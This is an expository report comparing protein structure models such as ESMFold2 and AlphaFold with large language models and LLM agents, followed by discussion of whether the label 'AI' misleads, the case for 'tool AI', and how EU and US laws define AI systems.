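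Alignments help ESMFold2 more on other tasks. For protein pairs in general, its success rate was 70% without alignments and 76% with them. For single proteins, its average lDDT was 0.85 without alignments and 0.89 with them, the same as AlphaFold 3's. ESMC therefore seems to have learned much, but not all, of the information in an alignment.

Other models predict some complexes more accurately than ESMFold2. On 18 multi-protein complexes from CASP16, Jang and colleagues measured an average TM-score of 0.752 for ESMFold2 and 0.838 for AlphaFold 3. OpenDDE, released later in 2026, scored 59.4% on FoldBench's antibodies, higher than either model.

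More computation also helps. According to Neurohive, ESMFold2's success rate on antibodies rose from 49% to 65% when it generated 1,000 structures for each target and kept the one with the highest confidence.

### The two models as a design tool

Biohub also ran ESMC and ESMFold2 in reverse, to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. The method looks for a sequence x and a structure s that make this product large:

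p(x, s) = p(s | x, t) · p(x)

Here t is the target's sequence. ESMC supplies p(x), which is high when x resembles a natural protein. ESMFold2 supplies p(s | x, t), which is high when x and the target fit together in the structure s. The software starts with a mixture of amino acids at each position and uses gradients to adjust the mixture until one amino acid remains at each.

Biohub tested its designs in the laboratory against five proteins involved in cancer and immunity. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the small binding proteins attached to it, as did 15–29% of the designs derived from antibodies. These results are more persuasive than another benchmark score because the designed proteins didn't exist before. The two networks had separate jobs, since neither term in the formula could have produced the designs alone.

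### Chatbots that write coordinates

An LLM can write a list of atom coordinates, because numbers are text too. Liu and colleagues asked four current chat models for the positions of one central carbon atom per residue, without letting them use any tools. They used 60 proteins of up to 300 residues from each of three test sets:

| Model | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent PDB entries |
|---|---|---|---|
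| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random walk | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

These are average TM-scores, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. The random walk is a chain that takes steps of realistic length in random directions. The chat models gave 707 of their 720 replies in a usable format but scored barely higher than the random walk, so they had learned the format of a structure file but not how to predict the structure.

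This result applies only to a single attempt without tools. The same models can explain how ubiquitin folds or write a program that downloads its structure.

### Fold2Reason

Liu, Shi and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted to know whether an LLM that learns about protein structures also gets better at other things. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026) presents their training method, Fold2Reason, which they applied to Qwen3.5-9B, an open LLM with 9 billion parameters.

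The training set contains 1,000 short proteins with 12 questions about each. A typical question is whether residues 23 and 147 touch. A program works out the answers from the measured coordinates, so nobody has to write or check them. The LLM is given the sequence and, for about two-thirds of the proteins, an alignment, but never the coordinates.

In a second part of the training, a small decoder network converts the LLM's internal vectors into atom positions, and a loss function measures how much these differ from the true structure. The researchers kept the parameters of the decoder and the original LLM fixed, and trained only a small set of parameters, about 43 million, that they added to the LLM.

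As a structure model, the result is poor. On all 334 FoldBench proteins, the scores out of 100 were:

| Score | Qwen3.5-9B writing coordinates | Fold2Reason with its decoder |
|---|---|---|
| TM-score | 4.55 | 16.88 |
| lDDT | 9.38 | 25.32 |
| Contacts | 3.05 | 6.90 |

Fold2Reason also beat four other general-purpose LLMs on each measure, but it had a trained decoder, while they had to write the numbers as text. Its TM-score of about 0.17 is close to the score of about 0.14 for a random walk in the *Calpha* tests. Qwen's much lower score includes proteins for which it gave incomplete answers. The improvement therefore shows that the LLM had gained some structural information, but not that it had learned to fold proteins.

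The researchers then removed the decoder and every other protein-specific part, and tested the LLM on ten benchmarks covering spatial puzzles, graphs, science and general reasoning. Its average accuracy rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, and all ten scores improved. The gain was 6.8 points on hard questions about graphs and 6.1 on spatial puzzles with images, but only 0.6 on a benchmark of biology research tasks, where one might expect proteins to help most.

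Three training runs with different random starting points gained 3.1 to 3.4 points, so the average gain is unlikely to be luck. The researchers also trained the model on three altered versions of the data:

| Training data | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real protein structures | +3.23 points |
| Answers calculated from a random set of points | +0.92 |
| Answers supplied in the prompt, for the model to copy | −0.09 |
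| Answers taken from other proteins | −0.27 |

Practice with the question format can't explain the whole gain, since copying answers didn't help. The answers have to fit the protein in the question. But none of these controls used real shapes of another kind, such as buildings or road networks, so the experiment doesn't show that proteins are special.

The geometry decoder added only 0.30 points on average to the 2.93-point gain achieved without it, and it made the result slightly worse in one of the three runs. It helped only on the spatial benchmarks. A simpler version, with the questions alone and none of the extra protein modules, gained 3.22 points, almost the same as the full system. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from ordinary question answering with a next-token loss.

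The gain also varied between models. With the same questions, Qwen's 2-billion-parameter version gained 5.41 points and InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, gained 1.53. Google's Gemma-4-12B gained only 0.07. The gain rose with the number of proteins up to 2,000, where it reached 3.70 points, but fell to 3.02 with 4,000. The model trained on 4,000 proteins had become worse at answering questions about new proteins but kept most of its general gain, so it is doubtful that the gain comes from knowing more about proteins.

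Liu and colleagues leave open whether the LLM learned to reason better, became more reliable at using abilities it already had, or adapted to the answer format of such tests.

### An LLM with a structure head

The same laboratory took a different approach in *Calpha*, published in November 2026. It attached a complete structure model to the LLM, again Qwen3.5-9B. The structure model is SimpleFold, the transformer-based model from the section on architecture. When a user asks for a protein's structure, the LLM produces a special token that starts SimpleFold. The LLM answers other questions about the protein in text.

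The LLM usually made this choice correctly. It started the structure model for every protein under four of the five ways of asking, and for at least 95% of proteins under the fifth. It mistakenly started the structure model for at most 1.4% of the questions that called for text.

SimpleFold normally gets its information about a protein from ESM-2. In Calpha, ESM-2's output goes into the LLM first, and SimpleFold receives only the LLM's internal vectors. Liu and colleagues compared this route with a direct connection:

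| Test set | Through the LLM | Directly from ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FoldBench | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| CASP16 | 0.635 | 0.682 |
| Recent PDB entries | 0.900 | 0.917 |

Predictions were slightly less accurate when they went through the LLM, especially for proteins of 300 to 600 residues. The two versions also differed in how long they were trained and which parameters were adjusted, so the LLM may not have caused the whole gap.

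Two further experiments show where Calpha's ability to fold proteins comes from. In the first, the researchers used an LLM without protein training and without ESM-2, so it received only the letters of the sequence. A small SimpleFold model scored 0.347 when connected to this LLM and 0.346 when given the letters directly, so the LLM's knowledge of text added nothing useful. In the second, they replaced SimpleFold's trained parameters with random ones, and the score at the same point in training was 0.270 instead of 0.672. Calpha's accuracy therefore comes largely from ESM-2 and SimpleFold, both specialist models.

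The protein training lowered the LLM's accuracy from 77.4% to 70.3% on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. This training was very different from Fold2Reason's, which seemed to have the opposite effect. Calpha's developers adjusted all of the LLM's parameters over 2 billion tokens, three-quarters of them protein tasks, whereas Fold2Reason used 12,000 questions to train a small addition to the model. When Calpha's developers cut the share of general text from 25% to 15%, accuracy fell by about another five points.

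### Agents that run structure models

An LLM agent can use a specialized program to predict protein structures. The best-known example is the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They used it to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against newer variants of the COVID-19 virus.

The Virtual Lab consisted of several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. One acted as the principal investigator, others as specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and another as a critic. They discussed the project in text, while human researchers set the goal and gave occasional feedback. The work was divided like this:

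| Component | What it did |
|---|---|
| LLM agents | Chose four known nanobodies to modify, selected the programs and wrote the code that connected them |
| ESM, a protein language model | Scored possible mutations by how natural they looked |
| AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes | Predicted how each nanobody would sit on the virus's spike protein |
| Rosetta, a program with a hand-designed energy function | Estimated how strongly the two would bind |
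| Human researchers | Made the nanobodies and measured their binding |

The system designed 92 nanobodies. In laboratory tests, two of them bound better to the recent variants JN.1 or KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original virus's spike protein. GPT-4o made decisions that a research team would normally make, but it didn't predict any of the structures. The experiment doesn't show whether people using the same three programs would have found better nanobodies.

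AutoBinder Agent, from 2026, extends this approach to the whole process of designing binding proteins. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting LLMs to other software. The LLM again selects which program to run and uses the output to plan the next step, while the specialised programs predict structures and design the proteins.

*Calpha* points out that the LLM in this arrangement can influence a prediction only through the structure model's fixed inputs. If an agent finds a paper reporting that a protein changes shape when it binds zinc, it can add a zinc ion to AlphaFold 3's input. But AlphaFold 3 has no input for acidity, so if the paper reports that one loop swings outward in acidic conditions, the agent can only generate more structures and look for one that fits.

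Agents can also study or improve the networks. Biohub's researchers split ESMC's internal vectors into 16,384 features, then had agents built on GPT-5 describe each one. The agents looked at proteins in which a feature was active, proposed a description, and tested it on proteins they hadn't seen. One feature, which ESMC had learned without any labels, was active at the "nucleophilic elbow", a sharp turn that holds the reactive part of some enzymes in place. It appeared in 75 of 99 such enzymes, which have 25 different overall shapes.

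In *AgentFold* (2026), LLM agents search for better designs for a model that predicts protein structures. They start with a version of ESMFold with an average TM-score of 0.648. One agent looks up ideas in a knowledge base and on the web. The LLMs propose the changes, but each new design is still tested on how well it predicts measured structures.

### Which differences remain

The architectures of structure models and language models are becoming more alike. ESMC is a transformer, as most LLMs are, and it supplies most of ESMFold2's parameters. Yet ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 form similar internal descriptions of a protein. Jang and colleagues found that a network with a single hidden layer could translate one model's pair table into another's. When they averaged ESMFold2's table with translated tables from AlphaFold 3 and two other models, ESMFold2's success rate on antibodies rose from 52.4%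 to 62.9%. If the tables had contained unrelated information, averaging them should have made the predictions worse.

The term "language model" also doesn't separate the two kinds of system clearly. ESMC is technically a language model because it learns to predict missing tokens in a sequence, but it can't answer a question in English. The distinction is even less clear for ESM3, an earlier model from EvolutionaryScale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, structure and function as tokens, and fills in whichever of them the user leaves out. It can therefore predict a structure by the same method it uses to complete a sequence. A later section covers how European law treats such models.

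The training objective and the data still make a clear difference:

| System | Main training data | What it learned to do | What a user can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC | Protein sequences | Fill in amino acids | Amino acid probabilities, internal features |
| ESMFold2 | ESMC's output, protein structures | Remove noise from atom positions | The structure of given molecules |
| Fold2Reason | Text and images, then questions about structures | Predict tokens | Anything that Qwen can attempt |
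| Calpha | Text, protein tasks and structures | Predict tokens and remove noise | Text or the structure of one protein chain |

Every system that predicts structures well, including Calpha, contains a part trained on structures. Every system that accepts open requests in English contains a network trained on a large amount of text. A system can have both parts, and the Virtual Lab shows how useful this can be, but neither kind of training has yet replaced the other.

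The systems also still differ in the range of tasks they can do. ESMFold2 covers more kinds of molecules than AlphaFold 2 did, but a user still can't ask it to explain a prediction or to take account of a published experiment. Calpha's developers hope that an LLM will eventually use reasoning to improve the structure it predicts, for example by working out why a first attempt is wrong. They haven't yet tested whether a written instruction changes the predicted coordinates at all.

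## The argument that the label "AI" misleads

People use "AI" for ESMFold2, ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applications. Critics of the term argue that this shared name leads people to believe things about one system that are true only of another.

### From a grant proposal to a product name

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, wrote a proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon to fund a two-month workshop, which took place in the summer of 1956. McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for the workshop's subject. The four conjectured that a machine could be made to simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence".

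The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the term was a marketing device from the start. The organisers hoped to work on programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves, and needed one name that would appeal to a funder. They also wanted to stand apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, also gives this reason and describes cybernetics as the dominant approach of the time.

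The term soon became the name of a research field, which has had its own international conference since 1969. Its early funding came largely from military and intelligence agencies. They and other funders cut back after two critical reports, one on machine translation in the United States in 1966 and one by the mathematician James Lighthill in Britain in 1973. Bender explains that during these "AI winters", researchers kept working on speech, translation and images, often without calling it AI. So whether a program was called AI depended partly on whether the term was in fashion.

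Later the word also came to mean a set of methods. Early researchers mostly wrote rules by hand, but over time more of them trained programs on data. Quanta Magazine quotes McCarthy's definition of AI as a field, "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", and then notes that the term now mostly means neural networks. Since ChatGPT, people have also used the word for single products, as in "I asked an AI". The name is still changing for reasons that have little to do with technology. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the most advanced systems should be called "super intelligence" instead.

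### The premises

The case against the label can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The label "AI" covers systems that differ in their task, their training data and the ways they fail.
2. Because of the label, people carry beliefs about one system over to another.
3. Some of these beliefs are false of the second system.
4. So the label misleads.

Bender applies the argument to AlphaFold. Bender's list of technologies called AI starts with systems that calculate a protein's likely shape, for which Bender cites the AlphaFold 2 paper, and continues with chess and Go programs, translation, transcription, recommendation systems, face matching and LLMs. In Bender's view, grouping them is part of the sales pitch, because a single thing that could predict protein shapes, play chess and answer questions would seem able to learn almost anything. But these are separate systems, and Bender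 says that even those with similar components are "all purpose-built".

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their vehicle dealer to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraud is common because buyers can't tell which claims apply to which machine.

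Narayanan and Kapoor compare ChatGPT with the software banks use to assess loan applicants. They think generative AI has made real progress, but that software for predicting people's futures often doesn't work at all. In one American case, such a program estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. The insurer then stopped paying, although the patient was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker.

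AlphaFold fits neither group well. It predicts, but a laboratory can check the result by measuring the protein, and the prediction doesn't change how the protein behaves. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a proposal to give kidneys first to the patients who were predicted to live longest after a transplant. This would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant. Even the narrower word "predictive" therefore groups AlphaFold with systems that have very different problems.

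Earlier sections give plenty of support for the first premise, but that premise alone doesn't show that a word misleads. Sinha compares AI to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, whose members share overlapping features without any single feature common to all. In Wittgenstein's best-known example, "game", chess and football have little in common, yet hardly anyone expects chess players to be fit because footballers are. The argument depends on whether people do wrongly expect one kind of AI to be like another because they share a name.

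### What people picture and what they transfer

When Americans hear "AI", they most often think of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology came to mind first. Chatbots led (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or LLMs (6%). No category for science or medicine reached the 3% needed to appear in the published chart.

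Many people also lack a more exact word than "AI". In an April 2026 survey by YouGov, 34% of Americans correctly identified what "LLM" stands for, and 48% weren't sure. But "chatbot" is a familiar word, so the public isn't in quite the same position as the people in the "vehicle" story.

These answers show which system people think of first, but not whether they apply what they know about it to other systems. A survey that asks about several uses separately is a better test. For Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a study with the Alan Turing Institute, 3,513 UK residents judged eight uses of AI in late 2024. They rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each one. The researchers subtracted each person's concern from the perceived benefit, so a positive score means that benefits outweigh concerns:

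| Use | See it as beneficial | Average net score |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% | 1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 1.17 |
| General-purpose LLMs | 63% | 0.38 |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | −0.07 |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | −0.56 |

The researchers conclude that the public doesn't treat AI as a single entity. All the respondents had been told that the eight uses in the survey involve AI, yet they judged them very differently, which is good evidence against a strong form of the second premise.

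People seem to distinguish systems by what they are for, though, rather than how they work. A mental health chatbot may run on the same LLM as a general-purpose one, yet their scores are almost a point apart. The researchers note that people may not have known the two can share a model. Someone who judges by purpose could easily distinguish AlphaFold from ChatGPT but still have wrong ideas about how reliable either is.

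Some of the results also fit the second premise. An earlier survey, in 2022–23, covered six of the eight uses when ChatGPT was only just becoming known. Concern rose for all six, including uses that have nothing to do with chatbots. Concern about AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. Worry about chatbots may have spread to the other uses, but each use had its own news stories in those two years, and the two samples weren't identical.

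British government surveys show a similar difference between general and specific questions. In the third wave of *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between pairs of possible applications. The application usually influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits listed with it, and they were particularly positive about detecting cancer. The next wave asked about AI more generally, and *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) reports that one of its six key conclusions was that perceptions were "dominated by concerns".

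Chatbots can't fully explain this gloom. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Large Language Models in the UK*, which surveyed people only about LLMs, found that 75% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots. The word "AI" probably also makes people think of other things, such as job losses and films about robots.

A small American poll supports this explanation. In October 2025, the polling firm Second Raven, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then used an automated interviewer to find out what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, while others had pictured search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. But the larger difference was between people who thought only about their own lives and people who also considered society:

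| What people considered | Share of people | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven sells this kind of interview, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary polls are inadequate. Still, its result suggests that a poll about "AI" can mislead even when everyone has the same product in mind.

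None of these surveys measured a transfer of belief directly. A researcher could test for one by telling half the participants about AlphaFold's results and then asking everyone how much they trust a chatbot's medical advice. If those told about AlphaFold trusted the advice more, the second premise would have much stronger support. Repeating the test without the word "AI" in the description would show whether the label was the cause.

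### Credit and blame

In some public statements, credit for AlphaFold passes to AI in general. When John Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, said that AlphaFold "showed the field what was possible with AI for science and medicine". Anthropic's plans in biology centre on Claude, an LLM, and The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026) says that hiring Jumper would give those plans considerable scientific credibility.

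In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Pushmeet Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, presents artificial intelligence as science's "newest instrument". The essay's examples include AlphaFold, new materials and mathematics. Separate systems produced these results, so the singular "instrument" is the kind of wording Bender objects to.

Neither Hassabis nor Kohli claims here that AlphaFold proves chatbots are reliable or justifies what companies spend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. A reader could easily draw that conclusion, but the mistake would be due as much to the reader as to the label. Some of the credit is also fair, because Jumper knows a great deal about applying neural networks to biology and may well improve Claude. But a biologist who trusts Claude's unaided guess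 about a protein's shape because AlphaFold won a Nobel Prize is making the error that the argument describes.

The shared label can also lead readers to blame AlphaFold for problems with large language models. Quanta Magazine puts AlphaFold and ChatGPT together under "generative AI", and describes hallucinations as a fault of generative AI. It also says that matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, is a major source of modern AI's "massive energy demands". These descriptions are reasonable in a short glossary, but a reader could conclude that AlphaFold is a large part of the energy problem. By the estimates in the section on training data, training OpenFold 3 used about an eightieth of the electricity needed to pretrain one large LLM.

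"Hallucination" is a less clear case of misplaced blame. An introduction from *WIRED*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, mentions AlphaFold 3's "structural hallucinations" in disordered regions. The word is best known from chatbots, but DeepMind's researchers also used it for AlphaFold 3, whose errors have a similar cause. Sinha objects to the word even for LLMs because it suggests that the model normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it, whereas the same calculation produces both true and false sentences. AlphaFold also produces right and wrong structures through the same calculation, though it gives a confidence score with them.

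The label "AI" can also lead people to mistakenly attribute the limits of specialised scientific models to LLMs. A climate scientist gives the example of differential equations in *The new AI for science is different*. In the older approach, a researcher trains a network on thousands of solved cases to estimate the solution to a new one. The answer is approximate, and nobody can see how the network reached it. An LLM can instead write a solution method that people can read, test and sometimes prove correct. A scientist who has used only the older networks may wrongly assume that every AI result is opaque. The essay concludes that the term "artificial intelligence" is becoming too broad to be useful, but accepts that some systems will be hard to classify.

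Not every belief that people carry across is false:

| Belief | Based on | Is it true of the other? |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from checked measurements | AlphaFold | Mostly false of LLMs |
| It can do only one task | AlphaFold | False of LLMs |
| Nobody can read how it reached its answer | AlphaFold | Partly true of LLMs, but they can write programs and proofs that people can check |
| It invents plausible things | LLMs | Partly true of AlphaFold 3, usually with low confidence scores |
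| Training it takes a huge amount of electricity | LLMs | Much less true of AlphaFold |
| It does worse on cases unlike its training data | Either | True of both |

The last row matters because someone could learn its warning from one system and correctly apply it to the other. The third premise is therefore true, but a complete ban on comparing the two would rule out some good inferences along with the bad ones. The label misleads most about what a system can do, what it learned from and how far to trust it.

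### Shared methods and shared people

A defender of the label can point out that AlphaFold and LLMs have much in common. Both are neural networks trained by gradient descent, both use attention, and both run on the same kinds of chip, so an improvement in any of these can help both. Google also developed both AlphaFold and its own LLMs, and the careers of AlphaFold's builders show how close the two kinds of work have become.

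In the summer of 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original authors had moved to other projects inside the company over the previous year. Some of these projects use Gemini, Google's LLM, while others concern enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Other researchers went to Isomorphic Labs, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company altogether. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves were more than a year old. The structure database and the prediction server remain open to the public.

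Jumper's own career is the clearest example. Early in 2026, he and a colleague, Jonas Adler, joined Code Strike, a Google team that worked on making the company's LLMs better at programming. In June Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and The Decoder reports that Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, were going there too. A day earlier, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had said he was leaving Google for OpenAI, so the companies that build LLMs were competing for the inventors of both technologies in the same week.

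Kohli told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had focused for nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". The company now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis would step down as chief executive and concentrate more on science.

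All this makes "AI" a sensible name for a field and an industry. Investors, chip makers and students choosing a degree have good reason to think about AlphaFold and LLMs together. But shared staff don't give two products the same abilities. Bender's argument is compatible with the two sharing components, so this reply limits its scope without refuting it.

### Are all these systems purpose-built?

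Bender's claim that every AI system is purpose-built describes AlphaFold 2 very well. Its designers chose one problem, built protein geometry into the network, and trained it on protein structures.

The claim fits current LLMs much less well. As the first section explained, one set of parameters handles many different tasks, most strikingly mathematics. In an interview that Democracy Now! included in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot's proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős was original and that the chatbot hadn't simply found it in the literature. LLMs have since proved major mathematical results.

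There are two ways to defend Bender's claim. The first is that an LLM's purpose is to produce text. This is true, but many tasks, such as writing proofs and programs, consist of producing text, so a system built for this purpose can be very general. The second, better defence is that post-training often targets particular skills, such as mathematics and coding, so an LLM's strengths partly reflect what its developers chose to train. But the skills end up in one model, and a user can combine them in a single request.

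Bender distinguishes three meanings of "general". In the first, a system works on new data of the kind it was trained on, as AlphaFold does with new proteins. In the second, a method works for many tasks if engineers train a new system for each one, as they do with transformers. In the third, a single system would learn as flexibly as a person, which Bender regards as a problematic goal. LLMs in 2026 fall between the second and third meanings. They handle many tasks without new training for each, but their parameters normally stay fixed while people use them, so they don't keep learning as a person does.

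Bender is still right that no single network does everything on the list. In the tests described in the previous section, chat models without tools were barely better than a random walk at predicting protein structures. An LLM agent can give its user a good structure by running AlphaFold, but AlphaFold is a separate, specialised network that computes the structure.

### AlphaFold as an argument for "tool AI"

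Some people who want to stop the development of AGI argue that AlphaFold shows how much good AI can do without being general, so society can have most of the benefits and avoid the greatest risks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and building trustworthy tools instead.

Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives an example of each property on its own. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would forbid full AGI, which has all three.

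Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, makes the same case. In a Lisbon talk reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he argued for "tool AI" in place of AGI. In a talk a year later, he used AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of controllable tools that have only one or two of the three properties, according to Web Summit's machine-written summary, *The 95% AI*. AlphaFold has only one, since it is extremely capable at predicting structures but has no other task and takes no action by itself.

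Aguirre accepts that this course would delay cures for diseases. The reply is that people can still have any great benefits of AGI later, once someone has shown how to build it safely, whereas a disaster caused by building it too early might be impossible to undo. This argument depends on how likely such a disaster is, and AlphaFold provides no evidence about that. Delay also matters more for people who are seriously ill now, who may not live to benefit from a later cure.

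The objection most relevant to AlphaFold is that it may be an unusually favourable example of what specialised tools can do. Protein structure prediction had a clear goal, a blind test and decades of curated measurements. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, describes it as work in a closed domain, where scientists already agree on what the objects are and how they relate. Much of science also involves deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. If few other problems resemble protein folding, specialised tools will bring fewer benefits than AlphaFold's success suggests.

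General models now also do research. They prove theorems, write scientific software and, as in the Virtual Lab, choose which molecules to modify. Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that AI had gone from high-school level to proving new theorems within about four years. Some opponents of a halt argue that an agent that can take over a whole research project will do far more for medicine than AlphaFold, and that the independence that makes it useful also makes it hard to control.

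Collins doubts that LLMs can do science at the frontier, because they don't belong to the groups of scientists who invent its language. New mathematical proofs don't refute this, since Collins counts mathematics as another closed domain. But the agents' work on nanobodies is harder to describe as work in a closed domain, because the agents had to decide which programs to use and how to combine them, even though people set the goal and did the laboratory work.

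Aguirre's proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026) leaves room for some of this research. It calls for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, but it also allows general systems of up to human ability and systems that answer questions without acting on their own. A mathematician who asks an LLM for a proof and then checks it could therefore still be using a tool. Bender says all AI systems are already purpose-built, while Aguirre wants developers to keep them that way, which makes sense only if some aren't.

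It is also hard to decide how general a model must be before a rule applies to it. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that a paper he co-wrote put GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 57%. If generality comes by degrees, a rule has to pick a point on the scale, and a model just below that point may do nearly as much good and harm as one just above. AlphaFold is little help in choosing the point because it falls so far below it. The difficult cases are general models that assist scientists under supervision one month and do the same work alone the next, once they have better software around them.

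## How laws that define AI treat the two

Legislators have to decide which AI systems a rule covers. They can define AI broadly, single out models that do many different tasks, or cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A broad definition covers both AlphaFold and large language models (LLMs), while a rule for models that do many tasks covers LLMs but not AlphaFold. A compute threshold can cover both or separate them, depending on where legislators set it.

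### A definition that covers both

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its current definition of an AI system in November 2023. The European Union used nearly the same words in its AI Act of 2024. Both define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, its degree of autonomy can vary, and it may or may not keep adapting after release.

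AlphaFold 2 clearly fits this definition. It infers a structure from a sequence and an alignment, and a chemist may use the prediction to decide which drug to make. An LLM also fits, because the text it generates is content. The word "infers" excludes ordinary software, since the Act's preamble rules out systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. Amber, the force field used to refine AlphaFold 2's structures, is therefore probably not an AI system by itself.

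American drafts can be just as broad. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal law from the office of Rep. Obernolte, defines AI to include any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets". It also mentions neural networks. Much of this wording comes from a 2018 US defence law.

The AI Act's broad definition of AI has few consequences on its own, because most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk, so its developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Protein structure prediction is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay doesn't affect which systems count as AI.

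### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties suit a model trained on text from the web, but a copyright policy would achieve much less for AlphaFold 2, because it was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which anyone may use without restriction.

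The definition gives no way to measure generality, so the Commission added a simpler test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

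The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It regards training compute as an imperfect measure of ability, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines apply the test to several imaginary models:

| Imaginary model | Over 10^23 FLOPs | Listed output | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text, 10^24 FLOPs | Yes | Yes | Likely |
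| Trained on text, few abilities, 10^22 FLOPs | No | Yes | No |
| Transcribes speech, 10^24 FLOPs | Yes | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Plays chess, 10^24 FLOPs | Yes | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems, 10^24 FLOPs | Yes | No | No |

AlphaFold belongs with the last example, because a protein is a physical system. The two conditions are only a guide. The transcription model meets both but falls outside the definition because it does only one thing. A model that doesn't meet both can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

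The Commission first proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOPs, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. AlphaFold 2, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, would have been below both thresholds.

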